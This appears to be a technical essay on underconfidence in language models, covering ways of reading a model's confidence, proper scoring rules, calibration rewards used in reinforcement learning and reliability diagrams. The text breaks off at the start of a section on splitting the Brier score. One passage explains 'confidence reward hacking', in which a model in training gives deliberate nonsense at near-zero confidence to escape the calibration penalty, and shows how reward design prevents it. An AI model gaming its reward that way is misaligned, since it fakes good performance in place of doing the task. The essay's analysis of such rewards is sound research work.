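# Underconfidence in language models as a calibration error

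## What underconfidence is and how a model's confidence is read

Language models can give a probability that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, writes "60% sure" after each answer, and gets 80 of them right. Its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too low, an error called underconfidence. A user who believed this figure would recheck or throw away many correct answers. Most studies of language models report the opposite error, overconfidence.

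Confidence here means the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model gives to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. A model is calibrated when the two match at every level of confidence, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the confidence, and the equation must hold for every value p that the model uses. Underconfidence is confidence below accuracy. The simplest measure is the calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A model with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80 has a gap of −0.20, and the negative sign means it is underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan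 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but calls the result "overconfidence", a definition borrowed from psychology.

On a multiple-choice question, a model may divide its probability among all the options, and its confidence is then the probability it gave the option it picked. If the model picks the most likely option, its confidence therefore has a minimum, which is 50% when there are two options.

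### Answers and events

Forecasts of events need separate treatment because a forecaster gives a probability without first picking an answer. If a model gives a 30% chance to an event whose true chance is 10%, the forecast is too high, but it is also underconfident. The model is in effect 70% sure of the answer "it will not happen", which is right 90% of the time, so its confidence minus its accuracy is −0.20. Subtracting the event's frequency from the forecast probability gives +0.20 instead, which looks like overconfidence.

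Under-extremity is the error of forecasting probabilities too close to 50%, which makes them too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Averaging can hide this error completely. If a model gives a 30% probability to events that happen 10% of the time, and 70% to an equal number of events that happen 90% of the time, its mean forecast is 50%. Half the events happen, so the mean forecast matches the overall frequency even though every forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

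Writers on forecasting often use "underconfident" for this second error, which makes their papers easy to misread. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call the average of several experts' forecasts underconfident and ask when to push that average closer to 0 or 1. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, likewise define underconfidence as judgments that are not extreme enough. In a small demonstration, they asked 75 basketball fans for the chance that the Chicago Bulls would beat Detroit on a given date. Fans who saw only that date said 72% on average, while fans whose question also listed two other dates for the same match-up said 63%. Tannenbaum and colleagues think the extra dates changed only how the fans turned their view of the teams into a number,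 not the view itself. If so, a forecaster can give probabilities that are not extreme enough and still pick the right side just as often.

### Calibration belongs to a set of answers

The example above assumes a "true chance of 10%" for convenience. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), on forecasting with language models, treats an event's real probability as unobservable. Similarly, a single answer can't refute a confidence of 60%, whether it turns out right or wrong. Data can reveal an average over a large enough group, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) adds that two models can fit the group averages equally well while disagreeing widely about individual cases. According to Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), adding up a calibrated set of probabilities gives the number of events that will occur, but not which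 ones.

So one correct answer at 60% is no evidence of underconfidence. Underconfidence is measured over a set of answers, and the same model may be overconfident on a different set. The set also has to be fairly large. Höltgen derives a bound showing that if the average error over a whole population of predictions is 20 points, at most about one in ten samples of 200 predictions will show an error below 5 points. With samples of 500, at most 0.4% will.

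Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out that a weather forecaster who says 30% every day of the year is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts carry very little information. We can measure the difference with Höltgen's rain example. A listener loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet without one, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. A listener who hears "30%" every day always carries it and loses 70 units over 100 days. Now suppose a second forecaster, also calibrated, says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half. The listener leaves the umbrella at home on the 10% days and gets wet on 5 of them, losing 15 units, then carries it on the 50% days, 25 of which stay dry, losing 25 more. The total loss is 40 units instead of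 70.

The second forecaster's additional quality is called resolution, refinement or sharpness. For language models, the common measure of it is AUROC, the probability that a correct answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Replacing every "60%" with "80%" would calibrate the model in the opening example, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5, and a user still couldn't tell from its confidence which 20 answers were wrong.

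### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and before each token its output layer gives a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of an option's label, such as "2", after the word "Answer:". This gives a fine-grained measure of confidence without asking the model to assess itself. Longer answers are harder to measure because the researcher has to choose a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens, and *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the result depends on that rule and on the answer's wording and length.

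A model can falsely appear underconfident when it divides its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model could be almost certain that the capital is Paris and still give each wording a modest probability.

Researchers also often rescale token probabilities before using them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the raw scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. They chose the divisor that brought confidence closest to accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. A divisor that large greatly flattens the probabilities, which implies that the model's raw confidence was much too high. The rescaled probabilities are useful for studying how the model uses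 its confidence, but they can't show whether it was originally over- or underconfident.

Researchers can instead ask the model to write out its confidence as a number or phrase. This stated confidence, which papers mostly call "verbalized confidence", is available even from closed models that don't expose their token probabilities. Forecasts of events usually take this form, as in "I estimate a 20% chance". But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it is often coarse. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state their confidence in the guess, every confidence figure from GPT-4o was a round number, compared with 18% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap of two or three points means little when a model rounds its confidence this heavily.

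Stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in answers that appeared as their own than in answers that appeared as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's.

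Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from whether it declines to answer when given the option. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with a fifth option to decline. With that option, it declined 56.6% of them. According to their fitted curve, the model was equally likely to answer or decline when its rescaled token confidence was about 77%. Declining therefore depends on both the model's confidence and the threshold for answering. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. This may well have raised the threshold. A perfectly calibrated model with a high threshold would decline many questions that it would have got right. This fault is called over-abstention and is separate from underconfidence.

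### When the readings disagree

These readings often differ for the same answer. Across the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, token-based and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 in an older generation of models.

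In Ni and colleagues' results, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 30% of the questions right but wrote "uncertain" after only 19% of its answers, which looks like overconfidence in words. By token probability, 88% of its answers counted as uncertain, including correct answers that made up 22% of the total. I would hesitate to call this underconfidence from this table alone, because Ni and colleagues set the cut-off between certain and uncertain where it best matched correctness. When 70% of answers are wrong, such a cut-off will put most answers on the uncertain side.

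*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the prompt alone can change whether a model appears underconfident or overconfident. Kim and Kang tested five small open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They held every answer and its correctness fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. After the bare question, mean token confidence was 0.149, and it fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, it was 0.732, and it exceeded accuracy in all 20. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the average confidence.

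A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a low probability to starting with a one-word answer. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. When their baseline prompt asked only for a short guess, the shift in calibration error was well under half as large. A claim of underconfidence based on token probabilities is hard to assess unless the paper reports the text that came before the answer.

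### What underconfidence is not

Polite hedging is easy to mistake for underconfidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of medical questions, counts implicit linguistic cues among the ways models express confidence, and phrases like "I think" or "you may want to check this" could be such cues. But a model may use these phrases routinely, whether its answers are right or wrong, and they have no agreed numerical value to compare with accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues addressed the lack of numerical values by giving the models ten set phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of probability 0.1 wide. The standing notice under ChatGPT's replies that it can make mistakes is even easier to distinguish from underconfidence, because it applies to every answer and doesn't indicate the model's confidence in any particular one.

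Underconfidence is also different from low accuracy. A model that gets 20 out of 100 questions right and gives each answer 20% confidence is weak but calibrated. Underconfidence tends to occur where models do well. Michael and colleagues found it on school-level science questions and reading comprehension, which most of their models handled easily. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% of answers right on average.

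A refusal on safety grounds also doesn't show how confident a model is. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still assign a high probability to the correct answer. Counting such refusals as expressions of doubt can distort a measurement. In a related case, Ni and colleagues left Llama 2 and Mistral, another open model, out of a test because both often refused questions that contained people's names.

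How developers train a model affects all of these readings. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Two kinds of reinforcement learning may follow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards a final answer that matches a key or passes a test. Kim and Kang repeated their experiment on the "base" versions of their five models, which have been through pretraining only, and found that the preceding text mattered less. Calibration error shifted by a statistically clear amount in 11 of the 20 combinations, compared with 19 for the finished chat models, which suggests that some of the disagreement between readings arises in the later stages of training.

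## How proper scoring rules charge for understated confidence

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, so a strictly proper rule penalizes understated confidence. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for understating confidence as for overstating it by the same amount, but the log score does not, and under some strictly proper rules one penalty is many times larger than the other.

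### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to report anything except what they expected. He complained that existing scores led them to hedge, because predicting a forecast's score is often easier than predicting the weather. His score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted once for "rain" and once for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Most researchers now count the difference only once, which halves every score.

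Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, and lower is better. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the answer and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the probability. Because the difference is squared, a report 20 points too low receives the same penalty as one 20 points too high. At p = 0.8, reports of 0.6 and 1.0 each receive a penalty of 0.04.

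The model in the opening example gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it reports 60% confidence every time, its penalty is 0.16 on each right answer and 0.36 on each wrong one, an average of 0.20. If it reports 100% every time, its penalty is 0 on each right answer and 1 on each wrong one, which also averages 0.20. If it reports 80% every time, its average penalty is 0.16.

Brier's example agrees with the formula. It rained on 3 of his 10 occasions, and he calculated that a constant forecast of 30% would score 0.42 on his scale, against 0.44 for a constant 20%. The modern scale halves these scores to 0.21 and 0.22, so understating the chance of rain by 10 points worsens the score by 0.01. The formula also gives 0.22 for a constant 40%.

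Squaring also makes the penalty for small errors tiny. Understating confidence by 2 percentage points worsens a model's Brier score by only 0.0004, so mild underconfidence will hardly show in the score.

### The log score

The log loss of an answer is −ln q if it is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). A model that reports p exactly still loses −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), because the outcome is uncertain. Subtracting this leaves the cost of the misstatement:

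p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q = p and positive for every other report, but it isn't symmetric around p.

With p = 0.8 again, a model that reports 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers its loss by 0.118 on each right answer and raises it by 0.693 on each wrong one. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these changes raise its expected loss by about 0.044. A model that reports 0.7 raises its loss by 0.134 on each right answer and lowers it by 0.405 on each wrong one, which raises its expected loss by about 0.026. The increase from overconfidence is therefore about 70% larger than the increase from underconfidence here. The difference widens as the overconfident report approaches certainty. A report of 0.6 adds 0.092 to the expected loss, while a report of 1.0 makes it infinite, because a wrong answer given at 100% has a loss of ln(1/0),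 which is infinite.

The log score penalizes reports that are too close to 0 or 1 more heavily, whether they are overconfident or underconfident. At p = 0.2, the order therefore reverses, and underconfidence loses more. A model that gets 20% of a set of hard questions right loses 0.044 per answer if it underconfidently reports 10%, and 0.026 if it overconfidently reports 30%.

On a two-option question, a model that picks the likelier option is right at least half the time. The log score then penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, except when the true chance is exactly 50%, where the penalties are the same. Open-ended questions have no such floor, so which error is penalized more depends on how hard they are. For forecasts of events, the log score penalizes under-extremity (forecasts too close to 50%) relatively lightly. If an event has an 80% chance, a 70% forecast gets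 a smaller expected penalty than a 90% forecast. If it has a 20% chance, a 30% forecast gets a smaller expected penalty than a 10% forecast.

The asymmetry almost disappears for small errors. At p = 0.8, the penalty for a report one percentage point too high is only about 5% larger than the penalty for a report one percentage point too low.

Researchers often limit the log score so that it can't become infinite. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used scoring rules as rewards to train a language model to forecast news events. They moved any forecast outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearest end of it, which made the worst possible log score about −6.9. With this limit, a model that reports 100% when its true chance of being right is 80% scores about 0.88 lower on average than if it had reported 80%. That is still almost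 ten times the loss from reporting 60%.

### Curvature decides the price on each side

Researchers have long had a general description of the rules that are proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised them in 1956 for any finite set of outcomes, and Savage built on them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of Savage's formula. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it starts from a convex curve G, one that bends upwards throughout. A report of q then earns

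G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the answer is right, and G(q) − qG′(q) if it is wrong,

where G′ is the slope of the curve and a higher score is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). This is the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the curve at q. A convex curve lies above all of these lines, so the expected score is below G(p) unless q = p.

The penalty for a misstatement is the vertical gap between the curve and the line. Under a strictly proper rule, there is a gap whether the report q is above or below the true probability p, but the gaps on the two sides can differ in size. The size depends on how sharply the curve bends between p and q. It equals the integral of |u − p| G″(u) over all values u between p and q, where G″ is the curvature.

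For the Brier score, the curvature is 2 everywhere, which recovers the penalty (q − p)². For the log score, it is 1/(u(1 − u)), which equals 4 at u = 0.5, 6.25 at 0.8 and about 101 at 0.99. When p = 0.8, a report that is too high moves toward 1, where the log score's curvature is greatest.

The formula also shows that, among smooth strictly proper rules, only the Brier score and versions of it rescaled or shifted by a constant give the same penalty to errors of equal size above and below p, for every p. This symmetry requires the curvature to be the same at equal distances on either side of every p. Any two probabilities are equally far from their midpoint, so the curvature must be constant, as it is for the Brier score.

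Savage studied a different symmetry, in which the penalty stays the same if the report and the true probability trade places. For example, reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8 incurs the same penalty as reporting 0.8 when it is 0.9. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, Savage proved that this symmetry also requires a penalty that depends only on the squared difference between the two. Swapping them doesn't by itself compare a report that is too low with one that is too high for the same true probability.

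A proper scoring rule can also penalise underconfidence more than overconfidence, the reverse of the log score. Turtel and colleagues trained models with five strictly proper rules, including Beta(8,8), whose curvature is proportional to u⁷(1 − u)⁷. This curvature is greatest at 50% and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, reporting 70% adds more than 25 times as much expected penalty as reporting 90%. Reporting 80% still gives the best expected score, but a model trained on this rule would lose very little if its reports drifted above that.

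### Tan and colleagues' definitions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, gave names to these asymmetries. They consider a model that answers a question, reports a confidence q, and earns f(q) if the answer is right or g(q) if it is wrong. Its expected reward is E(q, p) = p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q). The miscalibration penalty is the expected reward the model loses by reporting q instead of p:

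E(p, p) − E(q, p).

They call it an overconfidence penalty when q is above p and an underconfidence penalty when q is below p.

A reward rule has an "overconfidence bias" if, for every p and every error size δ, it penalizes reporting p + δ less than reporting p − δ. It has an "underconfidence bias" if it always penalizes reporting p + δ more. Each bias is named for the error that the rule penalizes less. The Brier score has neither bias because it penalizes the two errors equally. The log score has neither because the error it penalizes less switches at 50%.

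Their Theorem 3 gives a test for bias that doesn't require comparing every pair of errors. For a fixed p, the expected reward as a function of the report q peaks at q = p. If the second derivative of this curve strictly decreases in q for every p, the rule has an underconfidence bias, and if it strictly increases for every p, the rule has an overconfidence bias. The proof compares slopes at equal distances from the peak. When the second derivative is decreasing, the curve is steeper above the peak than at the same distance below it. Adding up those slopes over a distance δ shows that reporting p + δ loses more expected reward than reporting p − δ.

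#### A rule that is gentler on underconfidence

One of Tan and colleagues' rules, the Brier-log hybrid, which they credit to Wu and colleagues, scores a stated confidence of q as q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the second derivative of the expected score with respect to q is −(1 − p)/(1 − q)². This decreases without limit as q approaches 1, so the rule has an underconfidence bias.

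In a quiz from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold the examiner sets. A model with probability p of being right averages (p − t)/(1 − t) points by answering, so it should answer only if p is above t. Suppose the model takes this quiz once at every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers only when its stated confidence is above t. If it understates its confidence, it declines at some thresholds where it should answer, and if it overstates its confidence, it answers at some where it should decline.

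A model with p = 0.8 gives up an expected 0.33 points by declining the quiz at t = 0.7. It loses an expected 1 point, three times as much, by playing the quiz at t = 0.9, because the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 2.3 points to 9. Adding up the results across all thresholds with equal weight gives the Brier-log hybrid. Weighting each quiz by 2(1 − t) instead gives a Brier reward, with the quizzes that have the largest penalties counting least.

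The quiz resembles an older interpretation of scoring rules. Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses from simple two-way decisions. Each decision has its own threshold, and its weight is the curvature described above at that threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

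#### A rule that is gentler on overconfidence

A family of rules called Overconfidence-k lies towards the other end of the spectrum, and a larger k moves the rule further towards that end. With k = 4, a right answer earns (5 ln(4q + 1) − 4q)/4.05 and a wrong one earns (ln(4q + 1) − 4q)/4.05, where q is the stated confidence. The second derivative of the expected reward is negative but increases as q rises, so understating confidence always lowers the expected reward more than overstating it by the same amount.

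The table below gives the penalty for a 10-point error under five of the rules, calculated from their formulas. The rules use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | True chance 80%, report 70% (underconfident) | True chance 80%, report 90% (overconfident) | True chance 20%, report 10% (underconfident) | True chance 20%, report 30% (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
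| Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Log score | 0.0257 | 0.0444 | 0.0444 | 0.0257 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0029 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0029 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.0189 | 0.0386 | 0.0058 | 0.0068 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 | 0.0129 | 0.0096 |

The bias of Overconfidence-4 is fairly small. At a true chance of 80%, it penalizes underconfidence only about 14% more than overconfidence. Raising k to 1,000 doesn't increase that percentage much, but it reduces both penalties to about 0.001, a tenth of the Brier penalty. So rules at this end of the spectrum differ from the Brier score mostly in that they penalize all misstatements very lightly.

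### Does an asymmetric rule reward understatement?

All the rules in the table are strictly proper, so when a model's chance of being right is known to be 80%, its best report is 80%. When the chance p is uncertain, only its average matters, because the expected reward p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) is linear in p. If the chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, the best report is still 80% under every strictly proper rule. Tan and colleagues write that a model unsure of its chance has an incentive to lean towards underconfidence when the rule has an underconfidence bias, but this doesn't follow if the model can choose its report exactly.

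The asymmetry matters if a model's reported confidence can miss its target. Suppose the report lands 10 points above or below the target at random. With a true chance of 80%, the best target under the Brier score is still 80%, but under the Brier-log hybrid it is about 76%, because the hybrid penalises high misses so heavily. Training is imperfect in roughly this way, so an asymmetric rule could plausibly shift a model's confidence even though the ideal report stays the same. Tan and colleagues suggest a related use for such rules when a model has limited capacity or is difficult to optimise.

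Rounding has a similar effect. Tan and colleagues prove that if a model can only report certain values, its best choice is the nearest allowed value above or below the true probability. Which of the two is better depends on the scoring rule's curvature. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right but can only report multiples of 10%. Under the Brier score it should report 100%, which adds 0.0009 to its expected loss compared with reporting 97%, while 90% adds 0.0049. Under the log score it should report 90%, because 100% risks an infinite loss. Its best available report is then underconfident by 7 percentage points. Finer scales mostly remove this problem. Tan and colleagues used 101 values, the highest at about 99.5%.

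### Rewarding calibration without rewarding wrong answers

A model in training can also avoid the penalty by changing its answers. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence loses 0.16 per answer on average, while one that writes nonsense and reports a confidence near 0 loses almost nothing. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

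Adding a reward for right answers can keep a model from gaining by giving deliberate nonsense with near-zero confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is then p², which increases with p. But if the trainer doubles the Brier penalty and leaves the 1 point unchanged, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.08 points for an honest attempt and about 0 for deliberate nonsense. With the log score in place of the doubled Brier penalty, nonsense scores higher up to a chance of about 65%.

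Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward rule avoids this problem exactly when a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one, even at the lowest confidence. This limits how far a trainer can raise the penalty for misstated confidence to correct underconfidence. For the Brier score, the penalty can have at most the same weight as the reward for a right answer.

### Scores that don't charge properly for underconfidence

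If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, the probability of being right, regardless of the stated confidence, so the miscalibration penalty is always zero. This rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it isn't strictly proper because every report has the same expected score. A model that is right 80% of the time gets the same score whether it reports 60%, 80% or 100%. Any drift in its confidence must therefore come from something other than the score. In Tan and colleagues' training runs, this reward generally left models the most overconfident.

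Gneiting and Raftery describe a zero-one score for event forecasts that rewards a forecaster if the outcome they rated most likely happens. It penalizes a misstated probability only when the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. For an event with an 80% chance, forecasts of 51% and 99% both have an expected score of 0.8, while a forecast of 49% has an expected score of 0.2. A forecaster could therefore severely understate their confidence and still get the best possible expected score.

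ECE depends on stated confidence, but it isn't a proper score. Turtel and colleagues define it in the usual way, by sorting forecasts into bins of similar probability, taking the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by bin size. Because ECE compares only averages, opposite errors within a bin can cancel.

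Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 50% chance on the rest. It knows which are which but reports 70% for all of them. Over many questions, it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE approaches zero, just as it would if the model had reported 90% and 50%, without penalizing the underconfidence on the easier half. The Brier score does penalize the misreporting, raising the average loss from 0.17 to 0.21.

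In a finite sample, the false report can even get a better ECE than the honest one. With 50 questions of each kind, the honest model has an expected ECE of about 0.045 from chance alone. The model that reports 70% throughout has an expected ECE of about 0.033, because accuracy varies less by chance in one bin of 100 answers than in two bins of 50.

The problem is worst with a single answer, where ECE is the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome. At a true chance of 80%, the expected difference is 0.44 for a report of 60%, 0.32 for an honest 80% and 0.20 for a report of 100%. The measure correctly penalizes underconfidence but rewards overconfidence. Training a model to minimize this difference on individual answers would teach it to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

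## How underconfidence shows in reliability diagrams and summary numbers

A reliability diagram plots how often a model was right against how confident it was, so underconfidence appears as points above the diagonal. A poor Brier score doesn't show whether a model was underconfident or overconfident, because the score penalizes confidence that is 20 points too low exactly as much as confidence that is 20 points too high.

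### Building the diagram

A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). Each bin becomes one point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Along the diagonal, the two are equal. A point above the diagonal means the model was right more often than its confidence implied, and the point's vertical distance from the line is the size of the error.

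The table below gives the data for a model that answered 1,000 questions and only ever reported 60%, 80% or 95%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 300 | 75% | −15 points |
| 80% | 400 | 368 | 92% | −12 points |
| 95% | 200 | 194 | 97% | −2 points |

All three points lie above the diagonal. The model's mean confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 86.2%, which gives a calibration gap of −0.112. ECE drops the signs and weights each bin's error by its share of the answers: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.112. The two numbers have the same size because the model is underconfident in every bin.

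The diagram also shows at which confidence levels the error occurs, which can matter more than the average error. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 90% would discard 800 of these answers, 668 of them correct. If the model had reported its actual accuracy in each bin, its 80% answers would have been reported at 92%, and the user would have discarded only 400.

### Why direction needs a signed measure

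A model gives 500 answers at 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 500 at 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its calibration gap is zero. Its ECE is 0.20 because confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in both bins. On the reliability diagram, the point at 60% confidence is 20 points above the diagonal and the point at 90% is 20 points below it.

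ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that it can mix both errors in a single figure. This matters when developers try to correct a model. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023), a study of image and text classifiers, found that many correction methods overshoot and leave a model underconfident. If a correction moved confidence in every bin from 10 points above accuracy to 10 points below it, ECE would stay at 0.10.

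Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, proposed a signed version of ECE called the net calibration error. It is the weighted average over bins of accuracy minus confidence, without the absolute value, so a positive figure means underconfidence. Because the weighted bin averages add up to the averages of the whole set, the net calibration error is the calibration gap with its sign reversed. Unlike ECE, it therefore doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

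Groot and Valdenegro-Toro show how overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel, using an invented diagram in which the net error is zero but ECE is 60 points. Their real data include a milder case, a sentiment task on which GPT-3.5's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy but its ECE was 3.55 points. The sign of the net error is also easy to misread. At one point they describe GPT-3.5 as underconfident on maths problems where it was overconfident, reporting 99.8% confidence and getting 25% right.

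Overconfidence and underconfidence may rarely cancel out within a single test. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of neural networks, found that the signed and unsigned calibration errors were usually almost the same size, because most networks erred in one direction on nearly all predictions. Cancellation is a greater risk when a researcher pools several tests of a language model, since the same model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

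*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting separate numbers for underconfidence and overconfidence. The underconfidence part averages how far confidence falls below accuracy, counting zero everywhere else, and the overconfidence part does the reverse. The two parts add up to the total calibration error. Both are 0.10 for the model with 500 answers at each level, while the model in the table has an underconfidence part of 0.112 and an overconfidence part of zero.

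### The curve for event forecasts

On a diagram for event forecasts, the horizontal axis shows the forecast probability and the vertical axis shows how often the event happened. Forecasts that are not extreme enough produce an S-shaped or steeply tilted curve. The curve lies below the diagonal at low probabilities, because unlikely events happen less often than forecast, and above it at high probabilities. Plotting a low forecast as confidence that the event will not happen moves its point above the diagonal.

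If events forecast at 30% happen 10% of the time and events forecast at 70% happen 90% of the time, the forecasts are too close to 50%. A plain average of the errors can hide this because the two errors have opposite signs. Berta and colleagues measure the direction of each error relative to the outcome the forecaster favours, so both errors count as underconfidence, and the underconfidence part of their measure is 0.20.

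#### Slope and intercept

Two numbers can summarize the curve. They come from fitting a straight line on the scale of log-odds, where a probability q becomes ln(q/(1 − q)). This scale runs from minus to plus infinity, with 50% at zero. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the usual model as

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast,

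where β is the calibration slope and α the intercept. A calibrated forecaster has β = 1 and α = 0. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are under-extreme, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

With a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0, the true odds are the square of the forecast odds. The curve then looks like this:

| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
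| Events that happen | 1.2% | 15.5% | 50% | 84.5% | 98.8% |

A forecaster whose 30% events happen 10% of the time and whose 70% events happen 90% of the time has a slope of about 2.6 on a log-odds scale. Using the fitted line to correct new forecasts is called Platt scaling.

Medical statisticians use the same two numbers to check predictions of disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risk estimates were too extreme and too high overall.

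If a researcher fits the intercept α and the slope β together, α is the log-odds of an event that the forecaster put at exactly 50%, so it is a poor guide to other forecasts. For example, a forecaster who only gives probabilities above 50% could have an intercept of 0 and still be too low every time, if the slope is 2. To measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, a researcher can fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept.

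For confidence in answers, underconfidence may show up in the intercept and barely affect the slope. Fitting both numbers to the 1,000 answers in the first table gives a slope of about 1.1 and an intercept of about 0.7. At each of the model's three confidence levels, its true odds of being right are roughly two to three times the odds it states, so the error is mostly a shift of the whole curve. A slope above 1 can mean overconfidence when confidence is below 50%, as it may be on a question with five options. For example, with a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0, answers at 30% confidence are right only 15.5% of the time.

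A slope of 1 doesn't show that a model is calibrated. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that of 40 papers that used the slope, 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues add that even a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 don't guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal, because a straight line can average out bends in both directions.

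### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts which relate directly to the diagram:

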